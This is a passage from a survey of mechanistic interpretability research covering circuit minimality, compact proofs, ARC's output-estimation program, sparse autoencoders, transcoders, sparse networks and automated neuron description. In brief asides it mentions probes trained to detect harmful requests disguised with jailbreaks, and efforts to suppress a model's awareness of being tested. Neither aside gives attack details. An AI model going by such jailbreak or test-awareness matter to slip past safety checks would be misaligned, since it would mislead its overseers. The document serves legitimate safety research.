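The symbol ⊕ stands for XOR, which gives 1 if an odd number of the values it combines are 1. The network's output is the XOR of all six parts. Two equal values cancel, so v₂ cancels v₃ and v₄ cancels v₅, which leaves x₂. A circuit is faithful here if it outputs x₂ for all four possible inputs.

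| Grade | Requirement | Example | Checks needed for n parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one part breaks the circuit | All six parts | About log₂ n |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ | Up to n(n + 1)/2 |
| Subset-minimal | No smaller faithful circuit exists inside it | v₂, v₄ | n, if the test is monotonic |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller faithful circuit exists anywhere in the network | v₁ | Up to 2ⁿ |

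The full network is quasi-minimal because removing v₁ breaks it, even though v₆ does nothing. The circuit of v₁, v₂ and v₃ fails if any one of them is removed, but removing v₂ and v₃ together leaves v₁, which is faithful by itself. The circuit of v₂ and v₄ is subset-minimal because neither is faithful alone, but it is twice as large as the smallest circuit, which is v₁ alone.

The grade that takes the least computation needs only the binary search that Adolfi and colleagues described. Local minimality requires repeated passes through the remaining parts until no single part can be removed without breaking the circuit. On this network, such a search removes v₆ and stops, because the circuit breaks if any one of the other five parts is removed, and this leaves a circuit five times as large as necessary.

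### When greedy removal is reliable

The search gets stuck because adding a part can break a faithful circuit. For example, v₁ alone passes, but v₁ and v₂ together fail. A test is monotonic if every circuit that contains a passing circuit also passes.

With a monotonic test, a single pass of greedy removal always finds a subset-minimal circuit. Suppose the final circuit contained a part c, and also contained a smaller faithful circuit that did not use c. When the search tried to remove c, all of that smaller circuit was still present, so by monotonicity the test would have passed and the search would have removed c.

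Hadad and colleagues show how to construct a monotonic test. The circuit must match the model for every combination of an input from a region and patched values that arise from that region or a larger one. Adding a part to the circuit then replaces its patched value with its normal value, which the test already covered. This argument also requires that any mixture of activations from different inputs could come from a single input, which is a demanding condition because a network's neurons depend on one another.

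### Blocking sets and the smallest possible circuit

A subset-minimal circuit may still be larger than the smallest faithful circuit. To find out how much larger, Hadad and colleagues look for blocking sets, groups of parts whose removal makes every circuit fail. With a monotonic test, a group is a blocking set if the full network fails the test without it. Every faithful circuit must include at least one part from each blocking set.

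For example, suppose a behaviour needs head C and either head A or head B. Removing C breaks the behaviour, and so does removing both A and B. A faithful circuit must therefore contain C and at least one of A and B, so it has at least two heads. If a researcher finds a faithful circuit with two heads, no smaller one exists.

In general, the smallest collection of parts that includes a member of every blocking set is a cardinally minimal circuit. Finding that collection is NP-complete, but existing solvers can often find it. Listing all the blocking sets is usually impossible, but a partial list still gives a lower bound on circuit size. If the researcher in the example tested only single heads, the list would contain just C, and the bound would be one instead of two.

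Hadad and colleagues tested groups of up to three neurons in the MNIST network. The lower bound this gave on circuit size sometimes equaled the size of the circuit found by greedy removal, which proves that no smaller circuit exists in those cases. This was the slowest of their methods, and even groups of three become numerous in larger models.

### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

A researcher can also start from an explanation and measure how much it helps prove something about the model. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP layer, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Their average accuracy was 99.92%.

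The head attends about 3.4 times as much to a number as to the next smaller one, and it copies what it attends to. The order of the numbers and the direct path that bypasses the head hardly matter.

Each proof consists of a program that calculates a number from the model's weights and an argument that the model's accuracy can't be lower than that number. Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by the number of operations the program performs. The longest proof runs the model on all 64⁴, or 16.8 million, possible inputs and requires no understanding of the model. Shorter proofs use an explanation of how the model works to handle many inputs together and assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves out.

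| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1.1 billion |
| Treat attention and copying separately | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Also group the smaller numbers together | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Also reduce attention to a preference for larger numbers | 4 million | 67.5% | 4,000 |

The last column estimates how much the explanation leaves open by counting the values someone would still need to look up to describe the model's behaviour fully if the explanation were correct. Without an explanation, they would need to look up 64 logits for each of the 16.8 million inputs.

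The second proof needs about four million times fewer operations than the first. An attention head's output is a weighted average of what it reads, so Gross and colleagues could show that if the model is right on certain simpler inputs, which contain at most three different numbers, it is also right on the more complicated ones.

Across the 102 proof strategies tested, shorter proofs generally relied on more understanding of the model and gave weaker guarantees. The guarantees were tighter for models that fitted the explanation more closely. This suggests that researchers could use proofs to grade explanations, with a proof's length measuring how much the explanation simplifies the model and the tightness of its guarantee measuring how faithful the explanation is.

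A weak guarantee can come from a careless proof as well as from a poor explanation. Suppose two terms contribute to a logit and, depending on one of the input numbers, either the first is 0 and the second is 10, or the reverse. The total is always 10, but a careless proof adds the worst case for each term and gets 0. Avoiding this kind of mistake raised the guarantee in the third proof from 34.9% to 70.2%, while the number of unexplained dimensions stayed about the same.

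### Small errors that add up

Gross and colleagues found that the main obstacle is noise, meaning small differences between the model and its explanation that follow no known pattern. A hundred errors of 0.01 add up to 1 if they all have the same sign, but typically to about 0.1 if their signs are random. A proof has to allow for the larger total unless it can show that the errors partly cancel.

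This happened even in a one-layer model. The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices, and a simple pattern captures most of their product. But Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way. Their upper bound on the total error was then orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy guarantee useless. They suspect that in many cases no short explanation exists for why such errors don't accumulate. If so, the problem would probably be worse in deeper models.

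*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to score any causal explanation of a model for accuracy and simplicity, and lists follow-up papers from 2024 and 2025. Gross and colleagues had proposed responding to the noise problem differently, by replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens.

### Estimating outputs from the weights

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets out a plan for making such estimates. The centre, which funded Gross and colleagues' work, wants to calculate a network's average output from its weights instead of running it on random inputs. It mainly wants to detect rare catastrophic behaviour. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million probability. Observing it by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but someone who knew this structure could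 estimate each probability from about a million runs and multiply the three.

The centre calls an estimate mechanistic if it never relies on the assumption that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Its central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that every type of network has a mechanistic estimator at least as accurate as sampling with the same amount of computation. The estimator may use an explanation of the network's structure that is at most about as long as the list of weights. People don't need to understand this explanation, because only an algorithm has to read it. The summary of the talk *Low probability estimation* suggests that the principle could serve as a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability.

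In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) confirmed the conjecture for one simple case, MLPs with random, untrained weights and normally distributed inputs. Their algorithm calculates how the distribution of activations changes from layer to layer. In the first layer, each neuron's weighted sum is also normally distributed, and its variance is the sum of the squared weights. With weights of 0.6 and 0.8, for example, the variance is 1. If the neuron replaces negative values with zero, its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, which the algorithm can calculate without running the network.

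In later layers, the activations are no longer normally distributed or independent. The algorithm therefore tracks cumulants, a series of statistics that begins with averages, variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants measure how far a distribution is from normal. Tracking more of them takes more computation but reduces the error.

Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, their method needs less computation than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof assumes that the activation functions are polynomials. They also ran experiments on networks with the more common ReLU function and a width of 256. With two hidden layers, the best versions of the method had about 1,000 times less squared error than sampling for the same number of operations. With four, they had 10 to 100 times less. With eight, the most detailed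 version did worse than sampling. These comparisons count operations rather than running time, and the current code spends most of its running time on steps that add little to that count.

The method is especially good at estimating rare events. Wu and colleagues estimated how often an output would cross a high threshold, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples. For events expected only once in about 100 times that many samples, the relative error was under 30%. These estimates are accurate on average over random networks but, unlike Gross and colleagues' bounds, come with no guarantee for a particular network.

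### The problem of trained networks

Random weights avoid the hardest part of the problem because, as the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* notes, a random network has no structure that an explanation would need to describe. The algorithm can ignore high-order cumulants because they are small in wide random networks, but training can make them large. The Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to part of the base case in a proof by induction, and predicts that extending it to trained networks will be much harder.

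*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared two methods on small trained transformers. One extrapolates from the model's activations, and the other, importance sampling, searches for inputs that produce the rare output. Both did better than ordinary sampling, but importance sampling, which still runs the model on inputs, did best. In 2025, the Alignment Research Center reported substantial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where only the output weights are trained, but did not have a complete solution.

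For larger networks, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) plans to record structure as it forms during training, partly because the finished weights may not reveal it. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient method can learn anything from its code beyond what it outputs, and the same could be true of a network's weights. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account by an ARC researcher, says that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of using such structure to improve an estimate.

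In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's executive director considers it very likely that good explanations of neural networks exist. The director gives less than even odds to the riskier assumption that finding an explanation is not much harder than training the network, and gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete.

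## Searching learned features or sparser networks instead

A search takes less work if fewer parts matter at once. In an ordinary transformer, every attention head and most neurons are active on every input. Researchers have therefore looked for other parts, only a few of which are active on any one input. If 300 parts are active, they form 44,850 pairs, fewer than a tenth of the pairs of heads in Llama-3.1-8B. But researchers have to find these parts, usually by training a second network, and then check that they describe the original model.

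### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a long list, called a dictionary. Its encoder takes an activation vector x and calculates how strongly each feature is present. Its decoder adds up the directions of the active features to reconstruct x:

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = c + Σ fᵢ dᵢ

Here fᵢ is the strength of feature i, eᵢ holds the encoder's weights for it, dᵢ is its direction, and bᵢ and c are learned offsets. Training minimises the following loss, averaged over many activations:

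loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes each active feature in proportion to its strength, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

The toy network that stored five features as a pentagon in two dimensions shows how this can undo superposition. An activation of 1 along one feature's direction also measures 0.31 along the directions of the two neighbouring features. An encoder that multiplies each measurement by 1.45 and subtracts 0.45 gives 1 for the right feature and 0 for the other four.

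The penalty also shrinks the feature strengths that the autoencoder computes. If a feature's true strength is 1 and its direction has length 1, training minimises (1 − f)² + λf, where f is the computed strength. This is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2, so with λ = 0.2 the computed strength is 0.9. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, dropped the penalty and kept only the k strongest features on each input, which avoids the shrinkage and fixes the number of active features directly.

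Two companies showed in 2024 that autoencoders could be trained on commercial models. For *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic trained autoencoders with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in images as well as text, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and they explained at least 65% of the variation in the activations. Dead features, which never activated on a sample of 10 million tokens, made up 2% of the smallest autoencoder's features and 65% of the largest's, leaving the largest with about 12 million working features.

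Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations, using 40 billion tokens, and only 7% of the features were dead. When they replaced the activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. The same autoencoder scored 98.2% on a more common measure, which compares the damage from using the reconstruction with the damage from setting all those activations to zero. Setting them to zero does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction gets a high score.

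More compute reduced the error at a predictable rate, but the best fit to the results included some error that would remain no matter how many features were added. Gao and colleagues suggest that the activations may contain noise or some other kind of structure. Larger models in the GPT-4 family also needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and adding features reduced their error less.

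An autoencoder makes the search smaller on one input but larger overall. A dictionary of 34 million features contains 5.6 × 10¹⁴ pairs, about 5,000 times the number of neuron pairs in Llama-3.1-8B. Even the 300 features active on a single token form about 2 × 10⁹⁰ subsets, so testing every combination remains impossible.

### Autoencoders against simpler methods

Low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee useful features. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct every input perfectly by giving each one its own feature, and reveal no structure. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore tested autoencoders on a practical task, detecting harmful user requests.

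The simplest competing method was a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations whose weights are learned from labelled examples. Smith and colleagues expected a probe restricted to a few autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar requests, because it would be less likely to fit accidental patterns in the training examples. They trained the probes on activations from a 9-billion-weight Gemma 2 model, using harmful requests disguised with four jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), then tested the probes on other datasets and two new jailbreaks.

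The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar requests. A probe using a single autoencoder feature could not even fit the training examples. With about 20 features, a probe did well on requests like those in training but distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction also did worse than one trained on the original activations, which suggests the autoencoder had discarded relevant information.

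The autoencoder did help in one way, by revealing that the harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as how often they ended with a bracket. Smith and colleagues corrected this before the comparison. They thought they could have found the problem without an autoencoder, given more time. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, obtained similar results with simple methods when they looked for accidental correlations and poor-quality data. A post about that study, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, reports that autoencoder probes did not consistently beat simpler ones and warns that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to performance on other tasks.

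These experiments are less damaging to autoencoders as a search tool, because a linear probe needs labelled examples of a concept someone has already thought of. In *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, a December 2025 post explaining its change of strategy, the DeepMind team still considers autoencoders powerful for discovering things nobody was looking for, such as a model's representation of which people and places it knows facts about. The team recommends building a dataset when researchers already know what they are looking for. It also notes that autoencoder features did no better than a simpler method at suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness that it was being tested.

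### Transcoders and attribution graphs

An autoencoder describes what a model represents at one point, but not how the model computed it. A transcoder reads the input of an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output, so it replaces a step of the computation. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) used cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. This makes circuits shorter, because one feature can stand for a signal that the model repeats over several layers. As with autoencoders, the loss combines reconstruction error with a penalty on active features.

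Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest for the research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a reconstruction error of 11.5%. For Haiku, the figures were 30 million features, 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%.

They then built a replacement model by substituting the transcoder for every MLP layer. Its most likely next token matched the research model's on only half of a set of test prompts that excluded the easiest predictions. To study a single prompt, they therefore built a local version. It adds back the transcoder's error at every layer and position, and freezes the attention patterns and the factors that rescale the stream at their original values. The local version reproduces the research model's output exactly, but only because it includes the errors as unexplained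 corrections.

Freezing these quantities also simplifies how features affect one another. Each feature's input is now a sum:

input to feature t = Σ (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

The sum covers all earlier features s, the words of the prompt and the error corrections. If a feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 to another feature, it adds 1 to that feature's input regardless of the other features' activations. Because direct effects add up, researchers don't have to test them in combination. Features still interact only through the threshold below which a feature stays off.

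An attribution graph shows these contributions as edges between features. Computing it takes roughly one backward pass per active feature. With 88 active features per token, a 100-token prompt would need about 8,800 passes, whereas testing every pair of those features would take 39 million.

One of the prompts was "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the research model completed with "DAG". The graph showed three main paths, starting at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". On each path, features for the starting word activated features that promote its first letter in the right position. These activated features for "DAG" as a whole. Other features encoded that the text was an acronym that already had its N.

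Ameisen and colleagues checked this account in the original model by reversing the sign of selected features. Reversing the features for one word suppressed the features for its initial, and reversing either "Digital" or "Analytics" suppressed the features for "DA". "National" hardly appeared in the graph. They suspect it mainly affects where the model attends, which the graph doesn't show because its attention patterns are frozen.

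A full graph can have millions of edges, even for a short prompt. To prune it, an algorithm adds up the strength of all paths from each node to the output and keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the total influence. It then removes weak edges in a similar way. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. The table shows the trade-off for another acronym prompt. Completeness is the share of the important nodes' inputs that the remaining features account for.

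| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Even pruned graphs often have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, and Ameisen and colleagues say that understanding them takes considerable time and effort. Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a summary of the research, reports that only about 25% of prompts yield a satisfying insight. Whether an insight is satisfying is a judgement, so another team might arrive at a different figure.

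Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library that generates attribution graphs for popular open-weight models, and Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath introduced a set of replications and extensions by researchers at five organisations. Interpreting a graph is harder to automate than generating one. One step is to group features with the same role, such as three separate features for the word "digital". Ameisen and colleagues tried several automatic methods for this, but none was good enough to replace grouping by hand.

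### What the substitute costs and what it misses

Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder with 5 million features for the 9-billion-weight Gemma 2 model would take 6.9 × 10²¹ operations, or 3,844 hours on one H100 GPU. That is about a twenty-fifth of the computation needed to test every pair of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B on a single prompt, and researchers can reuse the transcoder on any number of prompts. Training a transcoder with 2 million features for the 2-billion-weight version would take 210 hours, about an eighteenth as long.

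Researchers also have to check that the substitute works in the same way as the model. Ameisen and colleagues altered features in both and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The differences grew considerably over later layers. The graph's estimates of how strongly one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects measured by ablating features in the original model. Researchers can therefore use the graphs to choose experiments, but they still have to run them.

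The graphs leave gaps on some prompts. When asked to choose the year in which the Second World War ended, Haiku correctly picked option B, 1945. The graph attributed this choice to a feature for text that follows the letter B. It did not show how the model identified 1945 as the right year, because that information acts through attention. On another prompt, a request for malware with scrambled spelling, error corrections made up almost all the nodes on the scrambled words, so nobody could trace why the model refused.

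Ameisen and colleagues saw features become more specialised as the dictionary grew, so a mechanism found on one prompt may involve different features on the next. When they wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", no single feature was active on all of them. Labels can also be wrong. In two-digit addition, where the researchers could run every possible problem, they discovered that a feature they had taken to represent any sum ending in 5 represented only a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. They could not check features for vaguer concepts, such as refusal, nearly as thoroughly.

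Transcoder features did better than the model's own neurons on every measure tested, though *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* argues that neurons suffice without a learned dictionary.

### Networks trained with few connections

Instead of fitting a simpler substitute afterwards, researchers can train a simpler network from the start. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) argue in *From Observation to Insight* that scientific models should be trained this way, because training for prediction alone may never produce an explanatory structure to extract. They cite models that accurately predicted the paths of planets without learning Newton's laws.

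At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places, which discourages the network from spreading one concept over many neurons.

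They then looked for circuits in 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they learned a mask that removed as many parts as possible while keeping the loss below a target. The circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as the circuits in an ordinary, dense model that predicted code equally well.

The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and nine edges. In the first MLP layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A head in layer 10 uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. The circuit therefore explains why the head attends where it does, which attribution graphs leave out. Kamath and colleagues extended attribution graphs to attention in 2025, but Gao and colleagues note that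 the result is usually not a simple circuit because the computation is spread over many heads.

Another circuit led to a correct prediction that the model would fail on long nested lists. To decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two, the model averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text and checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. Two open brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100, so in a long list the average can fall below the threshold. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way, which is some evidence that sparse and dense networks learn related algorithms.

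These are the most complete circuits in this area of research, but sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of the same ability, partly because current hardware handles scattered non-zero weights inefficiently. Gao and colleagues would like to build sparse models as capable as GPT-3. At that ratio, training one would take between 3 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁶ operations, or roughly one to eight times the compute for the largest Llama 3 model. So far, they have not kept circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of non-zero weights. They also interpreted three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day of work.

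The circuits are small because the network itself is different. This does shrink the search, but the result describes a model nobody would otherwise use. To connect it to an ordinary model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse network together with "bridges", which translate between its activations and those of a dense model. They changed the sparse network's representation of a quotation mark from double to single and translated the change into the dense model's activations. The dense model then became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar test on colons and line breaks had a weaker effect. Using bridges means researchers must again check that the substitute matches the original model, and Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary.

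More recently, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial share of the non-zero weights in these networks can be explained individually, a far larger share than in dense models. If that holds for larger networks, researchers could study weights one at a time, without first choosing a task.

### Splitting the weights of an ordinary model

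Parameter decomposition looks for sparse parts in the weights of an ordinary model. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first version, which needed too much computation and was sensitive to its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) made the method more practical but applied it only to slightly larger toy models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) was the first to apply it to a complete language model, which had four layers and 67 million weights.

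The method writes each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces, called subcomponents:

W ≈ Σ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

Each subcomponent measures how much of the direction vᵢ is present in its input and writes that amount of the direction uᵢ to its output. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the method can separate computations in superposition.

A second network estimates how important each subcomponent is at each position in the text, from 0 to 1. During training, the algorithm scales down the subcomponents, but never below their estimated importance. One with an importance of 1 stays intact, while one with an importance of 0 can be removed completely or in part. The loss has five terms:

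- the change in the model's output when an adversary chooses the most damaging removals allowed;
- the change in output under random removals;
- the total importance of all subcomponents, to keep the number in use small;
- a penalty on subcomponents that are important too often, to split up those that do several jobs;
- the difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents.

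The method tests removing different combinations of subcomponents. Suppose one subcomponent adds 2 to a logit and another subtracts 2. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that removes all supposedly unimportant parts together would wrongly discard them. This method also removes only one of the two, which changes the output. Like a learned mask, however, it can still miss a backup, because the permitted removals always leave in place the subcomponent it would replace.

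Bushnaq and colleagues found 9,972 active subcomponents in the 67-million-weight model, which used an average of 205 of them at each position. The remaining 9,767 have about 10²⁹⁴⁰ subsets, so the training procedure can try only a tiny sample. The table shows how well the model predicts text with different subcomponents removed. The last column gives the share of its training compute that the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

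| Subcomponents in use | Loss | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant ones scaled down at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Keeping only the important subcomponents therefore loses a good deal of what the model learned. OpenAI's GPT-4 autoencoder did about as well on this measure, at 10%, but it replaced the activations at only one layer of a much larger model. The decomposition also breaks down when an adversary searches long enough for damaging removals. The divergence from the original model's predictions rose from 0.8 with 20 search steps to 25 with 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such attacks would not be desirable, but the result means that many combinations of supposedly unimportant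 parts still matter.

The subcomponents reproduced the model's predictions better than transcoders trained in the usual way, for the same number of active parts. That comparison favours parameter decomposition because it trains on the model's final output, while transcoders normally train on each layer's activations. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained both for the same objectives, the subcomponents no longer had a clear advantage, although the transcoders did worse when tested on an objective they weren't trained on.

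Unlike transcoders, the method applies to attention layers as well as MLP layers. It found subcomponents that spread one job, such as attending to the previous token, across several heads. Because the subcomponents are pieces of the real weights, researchers can also edit them directly. Bushnaq and colleagues rewrote by hand the part of the model that predicts words for emotions, and the model's behaviour changed as they intended. Llama-3.1-8B is about 120 times larger than this model.

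## Describing a network's own neurons with AI agents

Autoencoders, transcoders and weight decompositions all produce a second object that researchers have to check against the model. The model's own neurons need no extra training and no such check. But there are hundreds of thousands of them, and for years most seemed to respond to unrelated topics. Since 2023, researchers have used language models to describe them.

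### Writing a description and scoring it

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of the older GPT-2. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Show GPT-4 the passages on which a neuron fires most strongly, with its activation on each token, and ask for a short description.
2. Give GPT-4 only the description and some other passages, and ask it to guess the neuron's activation on every token, from 0 to 10.
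3. Compare the guesses with the real activations. The result, called a simulation score, is 1 if the two rise and fall together exactly and 0 if they are unrelated.

OpenAI released GPT-4's descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. The average description scored only 0.151, and just over 1,000, or about one in 300, scored 0.8 or more. People wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did, and the method worked less well on larger models.

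A year later, the research organisation Transluce described every neuron in the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B. The model's neurons are gated, meaning each multiplies two weighted sums of the residual stream, after passing the first through a function that keeps positive values and brings negative ones close to zero. The product can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and researchers call these the neuron's two poles. One Llama neuron is strongly negative on text about the American West Coast and strongly positive on text about the East Coast.

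Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, generated 25 descriptions for each pole and kept the one with the highest simulation score. The scores can distinguish a precise description from a vague one. For one neuron, a description listing word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86, while "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01.

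On 100 randomly chosen neurons, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for a human expert who could revise each description to improve its score. But Choi and colleagues had trained their simulator on similar automatic descriptions. With an ordinary language model as the simulator, the averages fell to 0.38 and 0.34. The automatic descriptions therefore seem about as good as the expert's, but the 0.61 can't be compared directly with the 0.151 from 2023, because the simulator, the model and the text had all changed.

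Even a correlation of 0.61 accounts for only about 37% of the variation in a neuron's activations. The neuron also fires especially strongly on 20 of every 25 test passages. Choi and colleagues sometimes found that a behaviour depended on weaker activations, which their descriptions may not cover.

A neuron may also need more than one description per pole. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses several AI agents to sort a neuron's activations into clusters, describe each cluster separately, and repeatedly revise the descriptions. It split one neuron's activations into a cluster about causes and one about the use of prepositions.

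### What a neuron fires on and what it does

A description of the text that activates a neuron doesn't explain what the neuron contributes. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. It could be signalling to later layers to capitalise the next word, or it could be counting sentences.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, therefore looked at neurons' outputs. Because a neuron always adds the same vector to the residual stream, they could work out which words that vector promotes. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B promotes "John", both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper. Its inputs mix religion with computer security, but it promotes the same word each time. Choi and colleagues' description of the neuron doesn't mention John.

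Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to that fact. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they tested neurons as detectors of harmful text. Neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Smith and colleagues found something similar when they compared autoencoder features with linear probes.

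Transluce researchers have also traced circuits directly through neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that circuits made of neurons are as sparse as those made of autoencoder features. The tasks included subject-verb agreement and questions that require an intermediate fact. For these questions, the method recovered groups of neurons responsible for the intermediate step.

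### Cammarata's case that the tangled neurons were misread

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons had never been tangled, though he calls the essay an informal working hypothesis. He started the 2023 description project at OpenAI and co-wrote *Zoom In*, which contains the best-known examples of neurons that respond to unrelated things. He now works at Goodfire, which partners with AI developers to interpret their models and so benefits commercially if people believe that models are easy to interpret. OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*.

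Cammarata begins with a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it detects a V shape found in both. *Zoom In* also described a car feature that appeared to spread over the model's dog neurons, and took this as a sign of superposition. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. The circuit was the only one of its kind that the paper presented and, he writes, "the only one I ever saw".

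He then retrained InceptionV1 with now-standard architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. In the last layer, 99% to 100% of the new version's neurons were easy to interpret, compared with almost none of the original's. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller networks had coarser categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. They did not start storing unrelated things together, as superposition predicts for a network short of neurons.

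This is good evidence that poor architecture caused much of the mess in InceptionV1. It is weaker evidence about language models, which learn from different data and have far more to represent. The original architecture still produced messy deep layers when Cammarata retrained it. He followed individual neurons during training and concluded that even the least legible ones had expanded to respond to related features.

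Cammarata calls this pattern recursive generalisation. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think its inputs were unrelated.

In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job and 7% have two related jobs, while 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of weights, including Kimi K3. In 2023, the OpenAI project rated only about 1.7% of GPT-2's neurons interpretable on its most generous measure. The models, the tools and the definition of "interpretable" have all changed since then, so the two percentages don't show how much cleaner the networks themselves have become.

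The percentages also depend on how weak an activation has to be before the researcher ignores it. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other sea voyages and to steam engines, which could count as one function or several. Cammarata accepts this and warns against relying on any single score. But a person who already knows what a neuron fires on can often think of some connection between the examples, so predicting its response to unexamined text is a stricter test.

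### Goodfire's tests of sparsity, function and prediction

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, ran tests of this kind on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). Each MLP layer in the model consists of many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them.

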